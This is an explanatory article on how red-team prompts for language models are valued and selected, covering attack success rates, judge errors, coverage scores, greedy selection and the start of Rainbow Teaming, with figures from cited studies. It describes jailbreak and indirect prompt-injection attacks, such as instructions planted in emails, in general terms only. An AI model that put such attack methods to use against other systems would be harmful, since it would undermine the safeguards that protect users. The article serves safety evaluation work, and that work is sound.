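# Valuing red-team prompts and test cases for training and evaluation

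## What makes a test prompt valuable

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. The term comes from military war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy, and people in computer security later adopted it. To red-team a large language model (a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that reads text and writes a reply), testers write inputs that might make the model do something its developer does not want, such as give instructions for a crime, leak private data, or obey a command that an attacker has hidden in an email. Developers use these inputs to look for faults, compare models, and train models to resist such attacks.

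People and programs now produce far more test prompts than anyone can use. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models by planting instructions in material the models would read, such as emails, code files and web pages. After removing exact duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions for judging and 8,648 successful attacks. They built a benchmark (a fixed test set) of 2,679 attacks, about one for every hundred chats, by sampling up to nine successes for each pairing of a model with a target behaviour. The cap stops the easiest targets from filling the benchmark, but it does not determine which nine to keep when a pairing has more.

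Collections of red-team prompts and chats are usually too large for people to read in full. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners. One had helped run a competition with more than 2 million chats and thought it infeasible even to hire people to look at them all. Automation adds more prompts. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) reports a test in which a security team put 808 seed prompts through eight attack strategies and ended with about 15,000 prompts. *Chain of Risk* (2026) describes a pool drawn from seven public collections that still held about 43,000 prompts after near-duplicates were removed.

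Each use of a prompt also takes computing time, and a person or program has to judge the response. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) points out that for models that analyse program code, the judging may need a specialist such as a security analyst. A team with thousands of prompts therefore has to choose which to use, and it needs some notion of what a prompt is worth to do so.

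### Basic terms

The *target model* is the model that the team wants to test or improve. A *red-team prompt* is an input, written by a person or a program, that is meant to make the target model behave in an unwanted way. A *test item* is a red-team prompt together with a rule for scoring the response. The *judge* is the person, classifier or language model that applies the rule to decide whether a response is a failure. *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attempts that produced the unwanted behaviour, according to the judge. Red-teaming studies report ASR more often than any other figure, but it depends on the judge and on how attempts are counted.

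The *pool* is the set of prompts the team is choosing from. An *attack family* is a group of prompts in the pool that use the same general technique, such as role-play or hiding a request inside a translation task. A *failure mode* is a distinct kind of failure. Many prompts may expose the same failure mode, even if they come from different families, and prompts within one family can expose different failure modes.

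### What value depends on

A prompt's value depends on what the team wants to do with it, the target model, the other prompts the team has already chosen, and the budget.

The value of a test prompt depends most on its purpose. Asgari and his co-authors list four goals, taken from an earlier survey, that people pursue when they select test cases: finding faults, estimating how well a model performs, choosing between models, and retraining. These goals call for different prompts. If a team picks the inputs most likely to break the model, it will find many faults, but it cannot estimate the model's ordinary failure rate from them. A prompt that breaks two models does not help a team choose between them, however alarming the responses.

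Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter that treats red-teaming as a measurement problem, shows how the items worth using from a single collection depend on the purpose of the test. It describes an "item bank", a pool of test items with existing records of how difficult each one is and how well it distinguishes between models. For a broad screening, a tester draws evenly from every category of attack. To examine a suspected weakness more closely, the tester takes difficult items from one category. In an adaptive test, each answer from the model determines which item comes next.

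A test prompt's value depends on the target model. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) starts from the observation that an attack may succeed against one combination of model and defence and fail against another, and that running a whole library of attacks against each combination is expensive. Prompts also become less useful over time because developers train their models to resist known attacks. Dziemian and colleagues raise this problem with security benchmarks that still include attacks on older generations of models.

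Prompts differ in how much computing and reading time they require, as well as in effect. The most advanced strategy in the *LLMON* test, a conversation in which one model attacks another for up to 20 turns, takes far more computing than a single question. A team that pays per model call would compare what each prompt yields per call, while a team short of expert reading time would care more about how long the responses take to assess.

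### Standalone and marginal value

Near-duplicates show most clearly that a prompt's value depends on the other prompts in the set. Suppose two prompts differ by a few words and expose the same failure mode, one in 9 attempts out of 10 and the other in 8 out of 10. If the purpose is to find distinct failure modes, the value v(S) of a set of prompts S is the expected number of modes the team finds by trying each prompt in S once.

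Alone, the stronger prompt has a value of 0.9 and the weaker one 0.8. If the attempts are independent, the chance that both miss is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the pair has a value of 0.98. Once the team has the stronger prompt, the weaker one adds only 0.08, a tenth of its value alone.

*Standalone value* is what a prompt achieves by itself, v({p}). *Marginal value* is what it adds to the prompts already chosen:

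v(S ∪ {p}) − v(S)

An unrelated prompt that succeeds 3 times in 10 but exposes a different failure mode has a standalone value of 0.3. Next to the strong prompt it still adds the full 0.3, nearly four times as much as the near-duplicate. Prompts can also reinforce each other. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks as training material and notes that two modest attacks may complement each other if they cover different weaknesses, and so improve the defended model together.

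Near-duplicates are common in real collections. According to *Intent Laundering* (2026), more than 45% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used set, are near-identical at a similarity threshold of 0.95. Some of the practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had also noticed that many entries in AdvBench and BeaverTails, another well-known set, restate the same harmful action in different words.

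Redundant prompts waste computing and can also distort results. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, finds that one of its sets of 200 queries contains effectively 162 unique ones. Anyone who treats all 200 as independent will report a margin of error that is too narrow by a factor of about 1.11. *Chain of Risk* warns that repeated templates in a training set or benchmark can give too much weight to one source or one attack style.

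Similar wording does not prove that a prompt is redundant, however. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested models on each request in five forms with the same meaning. One form, chosen at random, uncovered on average 53% of the unsafe behaviour that the five uncovered together. A team that had deleted the other four as duplicates would have missed the other 47% on average. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) measures overlap between test items both by how similar their texts are and by how closely their rankings of models match. Two items can have similar texts but produce different rankings, in which case both may be worth keeping.

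### Credit assignment

Often, several prompts contribute to an important result that comes only later. For example, a tester might try a prompt that almost works, rewrite it twice, and expose a previously unknown failure with the third version. Similarly, a developer might train a model on 500 prompts, after which the model becomes safer. *Credit assignment* means dividing the credit for such a result among the prompts that led to it.

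The tester's first prompt never succeeded, but the discovery would not have happened without it. *CART* (2026) describes red-teaming that works this way, in which a system uses the cases in fixed benchmarks as evidence to derive further tests. A score that counts only direct successes assigns no value to a failed prompt that leads to a discovery.

Training raises a different problem because the prompts' contributions overlap. Suppose that training on either of two near-duplicates lowers a model's failure rate by 20 percentage points, and training on both lowers it by 22. Crediting each prompt with the improvement it produces alone gives a total of 40 points, almost twice the real improvement. Crediting each with only what it adds to the other gives a total of 4. The Shapley value, which averages a contributor's marginal value over every order in which the contributors could be added, gives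 each prompt 11 points, the same as an even split.

The team still can't decide which prompts to use from fair credit alone. If a third prompt lowers the failure rate by 8 points whatever else is in the training set, it ranks below the near-duplicates, which are credited with 11 points each. But a team with room for two prompts would lower the failure rate by 22 points with both near-duplicates and by 28 with one of them plus the third prompt. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues treat attribution and choosing a set as separate tasks.

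### An example pool

A pool of six prompts from three attack families illustrates these distinctions. The team has tried each prompt ten times on the current target model. An attempt counts as a success if the judge found the unwanted behaviour.

| Prompt | Attack family | Successes in ten attempts | Failure mode exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 9 | 1 |
| A2 | A | 8 | 1 |
| A3 | A | 8 | 1 |
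| B1 | B | 3 | 2 |
| B2 | B | 2 | 3 |
| C1 | C | 0 | None at present |

The team can keep three. For the arithmetic, we assume that the observed shares are the true success rates and that attempts are independent. Ten attempts are few, though. A prompt that works one time in ten would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, so C1 may still work occasionally.

If the team wants as many failing responses as possible, perhaps to train a judge, it should keep A1, A2 and A3. One attempt with each produces 2.5 failing responses on average, compared with 1.4 for A1, B1 and B2. If the team wants to know in how many different ways the model fails, A1, B1 and B2 are the better set, because the three A prompts can only reveal failure mode 1. A1, B1 and B2 reveal 1.4 of the three modes on average with one attempt each, and about 2.9 with ten attempts each.

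A team that could use only one prompt would choose A1 for either purpose. The choices differ only for the second prompt, which would be A2 or A3 for one purpose and B1 for the other.

The table is not enough for comparing models because it records results from only one. If every candidate model resists family A, all three A prompts produce the same result for each model and cannot rank them. Without further data, a cautious team might keep A1, B1 and C1, which range from an attack that nearly always works to one that has not worked yet. C1 could still help separate the models if it breaks a weaker one. This selection remains a guess until the team has run the prompts on several models.

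A prompt's value for training also depends on how well the model applies what it learns to other prompts, which the table does not show. If training on A1 also fixes the model's failures on A2 and A3, the other two places should go to B1 and B2. If the model learns to refuse only the exact wording of A1, A2 keeps much of its value. C1 exposes no failure to correct, but training on it may still be useful. The team also has to watch for *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would resist all six prompts.

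Suppose the developer then fixes failure mode 1, and the A prompts drop to zero successes in ten. They are now worth little for finding new failures, and B1 becomes the strongest prompt in the pool. One A prompt may still be worth keeping to check that the fix holds in later versions.

Six kinds of score address these choices, and they differ in what a team needs to use them. Ratings require the least, since a rater needs only the prompt's text. *BELLS-O* (2026), for example, includes an instruction that tells a language model to assess candidate prompts for clarity, realism and distinctiveness and to keep one from each group of duplicates. Training gain requires the most, because measuring it directly means training the model more than once.

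| Kind of score | Input it needs | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Repeated attempts on the target model, and a judge | Which prompts to use to reproduce a failure or check a repair |
| Coverage: the share of a stated set of risks, techniques or behaviours that the pool reaches | That stated set, and a label for each prompt | Which prompt to add next to a test set |
| Yield: new failure modes found per unit of effort spent on a prompt and its variants | A record of which prompt led to which variant, what each one exposed, and the effort spent | Where testers should look next |
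| Discrimination: how sharply the result on an item separates safer from less safe models | Results on the same item from many models | Which items to keep in a test that compares models |
| Training gain | Versions of the model trained on different sets of prompts, and separate tests of safety and over-refusal | Which prompts to train on |
| Ratings by people or models | The text of the prompts, and instructions for the raters | Which prompts to discard or examine before paying to run them |

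## Measuring whether a prompt makes the model fail

Most of the scores in the table above depend on the judge's verdicts. A team needs those verdicts to count new failure modes, compare models or tell whether training helped, so an unlucky attempt or a mistaken judge affects these results as well as the attack success rate.

### The procedure

A team measures a prompt's ASR in four steps:

1. Fix and record the target model's version and settings. These include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the maximum length of a response, and the *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word.
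2. Send the same prompt n times, each time in a new conversation.
3. Have the judge apply the same written rule to every response.
4. Report the share of attempts that succeeded, k/n, together with n and an interval for the true rate.

Repeated runs are necessary because most models answer the same prompt differently each time. At a temperature of 0, a model should always pick the most probable word, but *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) reports that two versions of GPT-4 still gave varying answers.

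The rule in step 3 is a choice. If a model agrees to write malicious software but the code doesn't run, the response is a failure under a rule about willingness to comply but not under one about usable harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that people who build red-team datasets define harm through such choices. The dataset builders make many of these choices before anyone computes a failure rate.

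### How many attempts a prompt needs

Wilson's formula is a common way to calculate the interval. With an observed rate p̂ = k/n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a prompt that has never succeeded, only the upper limit on its success rate matters, and we can calculate it more directly. A prompt with a true success rate of p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten attempts, this probability is 5% when p is about 26%, so C1's record of 0 successes in 10 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

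| Prompt | Successes in ten attempts | 95% interval for the true rate | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts, at the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9 | 60% to 98% | Over 99.9% |
| A2, A3 | 8 each | 49% to 94% | Over 99.9% |
| B1 | 3 | 11% to 60% | 97% |
| B2 | 2 | 6% to 51% | 89% |
| C1 | 0 | 0% to 26% | 0% |

Ten attempts with each prompt are enough to tell A1 from B1, because a gap this wide would arise only about 2% of the time if the two had the same true failure rate. Ranking B1 above B2 would take far more attempts. The team would need about 290 with each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 20%.

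The mean ASR of the pool is 50% (30 successes in 60 attempts), although no prompt in it works about half the time. The interval around that mean depends on which prompts the team wants to draw conclusions about. For these six prompts alone, it runs from about 41% to 59%. If the team treats the six as a sample and wants the mean of the larger collection they came from, the interval runs from about 10% to 90%. More attempts with the same six prompts would barely narrow this wider interval, because the uncertainty comes from having so few prompts.

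Real prompts can be even less consistent than B2. Angell and colleagues applied 33 techniques to 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training), and collected ten responses to each from every model they tested. An automated judge scored each response from 0, for a safe or irrelevant answer, to 1, for full help with the harmful request. For most prompts all ten scores were the same, but for about a quarter the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.75, and for nearly one in five they differed by the full 1. Some of this variation may come from the judge, which was also a language model.

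If the team tried every prompt three times and repeated only those with mixed results, it would save money but drop B2 about half the time. B2 has a 51% chance (0.8³) of not making the model fail in any of the three attempts.

In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) ran each of 384 generated attacks 50 times to measure its attack success rate (ASR). Many of the attacks had rates near zero, while others succeeded much more often. Running each attack once would have given a fair estimate of the average rate, but could not have shown which attacks were strong.

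A further experiment tested whether the extra runs were useful. It paired attacks that were similar in meaning but had very different success rates, then had a language model use the contrast to improve the attack generator's instructions. The generator improved more than it did when the pairs came from single attempts. GPT-4o was the attack generator, the target and the judge, so the finding may not apply to other models.

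Repeating prompts also leaves less money for new ones. With 500 calls to the target, a team can try 500 prompts once or 50 prompts ten times. Trying 500 prompts once gives a better estimate of the average failure rate and a better chance of finding something new, but the team learns much less about how often each prompt makes the model fail.

### One attempt or the best of several

The same sixty responses from the example pool give an ASR of 83%, rather than 50%, if a team counts a prompt as successful when any of its ten attempts works. Five of the six prompts worked at least once. Both figures are correct, but the 50% applies to an attacker who sends one of these prompts once, while the 83% applies to an attacker who can keep trying.

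Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* when two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared. They treat an ASR as an estimate of a quantity in a wider population, just as the survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate of survival among all similar patients. To define that quantity, a team has to state what counts as success, which harmful requests it is interested in, the conditions of the attack (such as what the attacker knows), and how it combines several attempts into one result.

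They say a comparison is meaningful if two conditions hold. *Conceptual coherence* means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Two-year survival under one treatment, for example, is not worth comparing with three-year survival under another. *Measurement validity* means that each ASR accurately measures what it is supposed to.

Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared two ways to attack Llama 2 13B Chat. Varying the settings that control how the model picks its words had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89, while adding an optimised string of characters to the request had an ASR of 0.31. But the 0.89 was for the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the 0.31 was for a single response. With 392 attempts, a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

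Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, sampling 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. The one-shot ASR stayed around 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 ASR, which counts a request as successful if the model fails in any of the 49 responses, rose as the settings became more random.

The two figures can differ like this because the best-of-49 rate depends on how the successes are spread across prompts. If a prompt works with probability p, at least one of K attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. If 20 prompts in 100 always work and the other 80 never do, the one-shot and best-of-49 ASRs are both 20%. If all 100 prompts work one time in five, the one-shot ASR is still 20%, but the best-of-49 ASR is almost 100%. Settings that made the output more random moved the model towards this second pattern: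 many requests became less likely to succeed, but more requests had some chance of succeeding.

Repetition alone can produce a success rate that looks like a sophisticated attack's. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 harmful requests from another study and sent each one unmodified to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, anyone who reports a best-of-50 result for a new attack should also report the success rate from sending the unmodified request 50 times.

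The same 160 requests show a failure of measurement validity. The collection was supposed to contain requests that AI companies' policies forbid, but some ask for things like tips on using adult dating apps. For the ten requests about political activities, the original study reported an ASR of over 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and clearly be allowed in two. A high success rate on such prompts mostly shows that the model answers acceptable questions.

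### How judge errors distort the rate

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable responses that it correctly leaves alone. If the true failure rate is α, the share of responses that the judge flags is on average

sensitivity × α + (1 − specificity) × (1 − α)

Suppose a team tries 1,000 prompts once each, and 2% of the responses are real failures. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

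| | Real failures | Acceptable responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the response | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Judge does not flag it | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 949 of the 1,000 responses, but only 18 of the 67 it flags, or 27%, are real failures, and the measured ASR of 6.7% is more than three times the true rate. This *base-rate problem* arises because acceptable responses outnumber failures 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are real failures. If half the responses were real failures, 95% of the same judge's flags would be correct.

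A benchmark built from the 67 apparently successful prompts would consist mostly of prompts that had not worked. The problem gets worse as models become safer. If the true failure rate were 0.2%, fewer than 4% of this judge's flags would be correct.

Counting the best of several attempts makes judge error a bigger problem, because each extra response gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm. If the judge's errors are independent, a prompt that never works will be flagged at least once in ten attempts 40% of the time, and at least once in 50 attempts 92% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues deliberately set judge error aside in their resampling experiments, so false alarms may account for part of the 83% above.

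Judge errors can also make equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. On one model, the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84%, which gives an average ASR of 46%. On the other, it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, which gives an average ASR of 60%. They also cite published results in which the choice of judge changed which model looked safer. Under a rule-based judge, an attack had an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

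### Tests of judges against human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests how well automated safety judges agree with people. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open-weight models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a common set of harmful requests. People then rated 6,642 of the responses for willingness to comply, on a five-point scale from refusal to full compliance. Harmful instructions could therefore still count as a failure even if they would not work in practice.

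The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four published judges on a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time. Many of the judges did little better than guessing. On unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

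A different threshold for flagging responses would not have solved the problem. The researchers also calculated the AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC of a judge called JailJudge on responses from Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

People labelled only responses that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, which excluded most of the plain refusals. Because plain refusals are easy to recognise, the four judges would probably have scored much higher on a complete set of responses. These accuracies therefore aren't reliable estimates of a judge's general sensitivity or specificity, but they do apply to a team that already has a set of apparent successes and wants an automated judge to pick out the real ones.

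The labels also suggest that only about 22% of StrongREJECT's flags were correct. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper reverses the percentages, giving 78% as harmful, but the counts fit its remark that the number of responses falls at each higher level of harm. Angell and colleagues had chosen a version of StrongREJECT because weaker judges often counted any non-refusal as a success. Even a judge that researchers choose for its strictness may wrongly flag many responses to attacks as harmful.

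Judges may make mistakes partly because they react to the style of a response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a 2025 test by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Responses to attacks often have an unusual style, and style also varies between models, so a judge that did well in its original tests may do badly on a new combination of model and attack.

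An accuracy figure can also hide the direction of a judge's errors. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points, with the correct verdict known for every point. The judge got 4.7% of the points wrong overall, but it accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Grading science answers is a different task from judging safety, but a safety judge with errors this lopsided would bias the ASR in one direction.

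Zhu also shows that measuring how consistent a judge's verdicts are with each other cannot replace correct labels. A standard measure of internal consistency was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for perfect ones. The value depended mainly on the set of answers and did not show how accurate the judge was.

### Remedies for judge error

The simplest remedy is for people to check the responses that the judge flags. In the example above, someone would read 67 responses instead of 1,000 and remove all 49 false alarms. This is enough if the team only wants prompts that make the model fail, but it does not find the two failures that the judge missed. A random check of 100 of the 933 unflagged responses would include at least one of those two only about 20% of the time, so measuring a judge's sensitivity takes many labels when failures are rare.

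If the team wants an accurate rate, it can correct for the judge's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate ≈ (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%, which is the true rate. The team must estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses labelled by both people and the judge, and its interval for the true rate should include the uncertainty in those estimates. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test responses and 200 human labels. Their corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few values of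 the true rate. The correction also removed most of the bias in votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, but they did not test it on safety verdicts.

When failures are rare, a small error in the specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. If the specificity in the example were 94% instead of 95%, the same 67 flags would imply a true rate of 0.8%, and if it were 96%, they would imply 3.1%. With 100 human-labelled acceptable responses, the standard error of the specificity is about 2 percentage points, which is too large to tell these cases apart. The team would need about 1,900 such labels to reduce it to half a point. Nearly all the uncertainty in this example comes from the specificity, so most of the labelling effort should go to acceptable responses.

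Measuring a judge's errors on one model and reusing the result for others requires fewer labels, but it can make comparisons between models wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology exam questions, a judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model and only 0.09 on answers from another. In the biology test, a comparison that used one shared correction for both models ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence.

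Safety judges are likely to have the same problem, although these verdicts were not about safety either. The correction by Lee and colleagues assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled and test responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that a judge's accuracy changes with both the target model and the attack. A team that compares models or attacks should therefore label some responses from each and report the judge's error rates separately.

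*A Coin Flip for Safety* makes a simpler adjustment by multiplying the ASR by the share of flags that are correct. In the example, 6.7% × 27% gives 1.8%, slightly below the true rate because the adjustment ignores missed failures. In one of the paper's comparisons, the adjustment changed the ranking of the attacks. An attack that tries many random variations of a prompt and keeps the best result had the highest raw ASR but the lowest adjusted ASR. This attack benefits from the judge's false alarms without being designed to, whereas some other attacks use the judge's score directly to search for a better prompt.

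Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, one judge's accuracy would not depend on whether the others were right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that all the other judges got wrong. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Agreement between judges is therefore not enough reason to accept a verdict, though disagreement can still be a useful sign that a person should look at the response.

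Collecting several flagged responses for each request is more promising. The researchers found that this raised the chance that at least one was a real failure. If each flag had a 27% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a team would need ten flagged responses to be 95% sure that at least one was real. In practice it may need more, because a judge that wrongly flags one response to a prompt may well wrongly flag the next for the same reason.

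A team could also keep only the requests that are easy to judge. In the same study, keeping the 41 requests on which the judges did best raised average accuracy to only 70%, from a baseline that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Filtering this way also changes what the test measures, because subtle harms are the most likely to be dropped.

### What ASR can decide

One success that a person has checked is enough to show that a failure is possible. The success rate becomes useful when the team wants to reproduce the failure or confirm a repair, because it determines how many attempts the test needs. If A1 drops from 9 successes in 10 attempts to none, something has clearly changed. But if B2 drops from 2 to none, the repair may have done nothing, because a prompt with a true rate of 20% fails 10 times in a row 11% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% would take 14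 failed attempts in a row.

Evaluators can use attack success rate (ASR) to compare two models, or two versions of one model, if the prompts, the number of attempts and the rule for success are the same and the judge's error rates are similar for both. ASR cannot estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, and it reflects the severity of failures only if the rule for success includes severity. A high ASR also does not show that a prompt is good training material, so that must be measured separately.

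The main weakness of ASR for choosing a set of prompts is that it measures only each prompt's value on its own. In the example pool, it therefore favours three prompts that all expose failure mode 1.

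## Scoring a prompt by what it adds to coverage

To score prompts by coverage, a team lists the risks, techniques or behaviours it wants to cover and labels each prompt with the ones it reaches. A prompt's score is the number of its labels that no chosen prompt already has. For example, once the team has chosen A1, A2 scores zero because both expose failure mode 1.

### What to count

A team can count coverage over a taxonomy, over distances between texts, or over the target model's behaviour.

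A taxonomy is usually a grid, with risks such as fraud or self-harm along one side and attack techniques along the other. The team has to decide who assigns prompts to cells and how finely to divide the grid. It also has to decide whether an unsuccessful prompt fills its cell, which it does if the team wants to know what it has tested, but not if it wants to know where the model fails. Ten risks and ten techniques make 100 cells, which 100 prompts can fill. If the team splits every risk in two, there are 200 cells, and the same prompts fill at most half of them.

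Measuring the distance between texts requires no categories. An *embedding model* turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The team still has to choose the model and decide which differences matter. For example, two requests about different crimes may have distant embeddings even if they use the same role-play.

A team can measure coverage of the model's behaviour by grouping its failures or by recording which internal parts of the model the prompts activate. Failure modes are closest to what most teams want to find, but counting them requires running every prompt, judging the responses, and deciding which failures to treat as the same. Recording internal activity requires access that outside testers often lack.

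The choice changes which prompts look best in the example pool:

| Chosen prompts | Mean ASR | Attack families reached | Failure modes reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 83% | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| A1, B1, C1 | 40% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| A1, B1, B2 | 47% | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

A team that counts attack families would choose A1, B1 and C1 and miss failure mode 3, because B1 and B2 belong to the same family.

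### Common formulas

*Self-BLEU* measures how much the wording of the prompts overlaps. It uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many of a text's words and short phrases also occur in a set of reference texts. For n prompts,

self-BLEU = (1/n) × Σᵢ BLEU(xᵢ, the other prompts)

A lower value means more varied wording. If the score counts only single words, "Write a song about rain" scores 0.8 against "write a poem about rain" because it shares four of its five words. "Compose verses on wet weather" shares no words with the poem request and scores 0, although it asks for almost the same thing.

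*Mean embedding distance* averages over all pairs of prompts:

D = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σᵢ<ⱼ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))

Here eᵢ is the embedding of prompt i, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A higher value of the measure means a more varied set.

For a grid, coverage is the number of filled cells divided by the total number of cells. The *quality-diversity score*, or QD-Score, also takes into account how well the prompts work. It adds up the quality q of the best prompt in each filled cell:

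QD-Score = Σ q(best prompt in the cell), over all filled cells

If the cells are failure modes and q is the observed success rate, the set A1, B1 and B2 scores 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.4, while the set A1, A2 and A3 scores 0.9.

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) set q to a safety classifier's probability that the response is unsafe. Their results show why a team should report coverage next to the QD-Score. Two of the attack generators they tested on Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same QD-Score (64.0 and 64.4), but one filled 75% of the grid with weaker attacks and the other filled 58% with stronger ones.

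### Choosing prompts one at a time

Greedy selection is the simplest way to build a set from marginal values. The team picks the prompt with the highest value, recalculates what every remaining prompt would add, and repeats until it has used up its budget. The table applies this to the example pool, using the expected number of failure modes found with one attempt per prompt.

| Prompt | Value alone | Value added after A1 | Value added after A1 and B1 |
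|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | **0.90** | – | – |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A3 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| B1 | 0.30 | **0.30** | – |
| B2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.20** |
| C1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Greedy selection picks A1, B1 and B2. Without the recalculation, the team would pick A1, A2 and A3.

Greedy selection does not always find the best set. Suppose a team can keep two prompts and wants to fill six cells. Prompt P fills cells 2 to 5, Q fills cells 1 to 3, and R fills cells 4 to 6. Greedy selection takes P first, and then Q or R adds only one more cell, for a total of five. Q and R together would have filled all six.

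The shortfall has a limit if adding a prompt never lowers the value of a set and if returns diminish. *Diminishing returns* means that a prompt never adds more to a large set than it would add to a smaller set contained in it:

v(S ∪ {p}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {p}) − v(T), whenever T contains all of S

Let V be the value of the best possible set of k prompts, and S the prompts chosen so far. Adding the whole best set to S would raise the value to at least V, so those k prompts together add at least V − v(S). Because returns diminish, at least one of them would add at least (V − v(S))/k to S by itself. The greedy choice adds at least as much, so every step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap between v(S) and V.

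After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × V. This is always less than V/e, or about 37% of V, so greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible value. For three prompts the guarantee is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.

Counts of filled cells and the expected number of failure modes both meet the conditions for the guarantee, but mean embedding distance does not. Two prompts whose embeddings are at right angles have a cosine distance of 1. Adding a third prompt whose embedding lies halfway between them lowers the mean distance to 0.53, even if that prompt exposes a new failure. The guarantee also applies only to the value the team has calculated, so if the labels are wrong, greedy selection will fill the wrong cells.

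### Rainbow Teaming

Greedy selection chooses from prompts that already exist. In 2024, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues published *Rainbow Teaming*, a method that generates new prompts to fill a grid. It adapts an older search algorithm called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution found so far in each cell. Their grid, which they call the archive, had ten risk categories and ten attack styles, with room for one prompt in each of its 100 cells. The search works as follows:

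1. A language model writes starting prompts for the risk categories and adapts them to the attack styles.
2. The program picks a prompt from the archive at random, together with a different cell to aim for. It favours cells whose current prompts work poorly.
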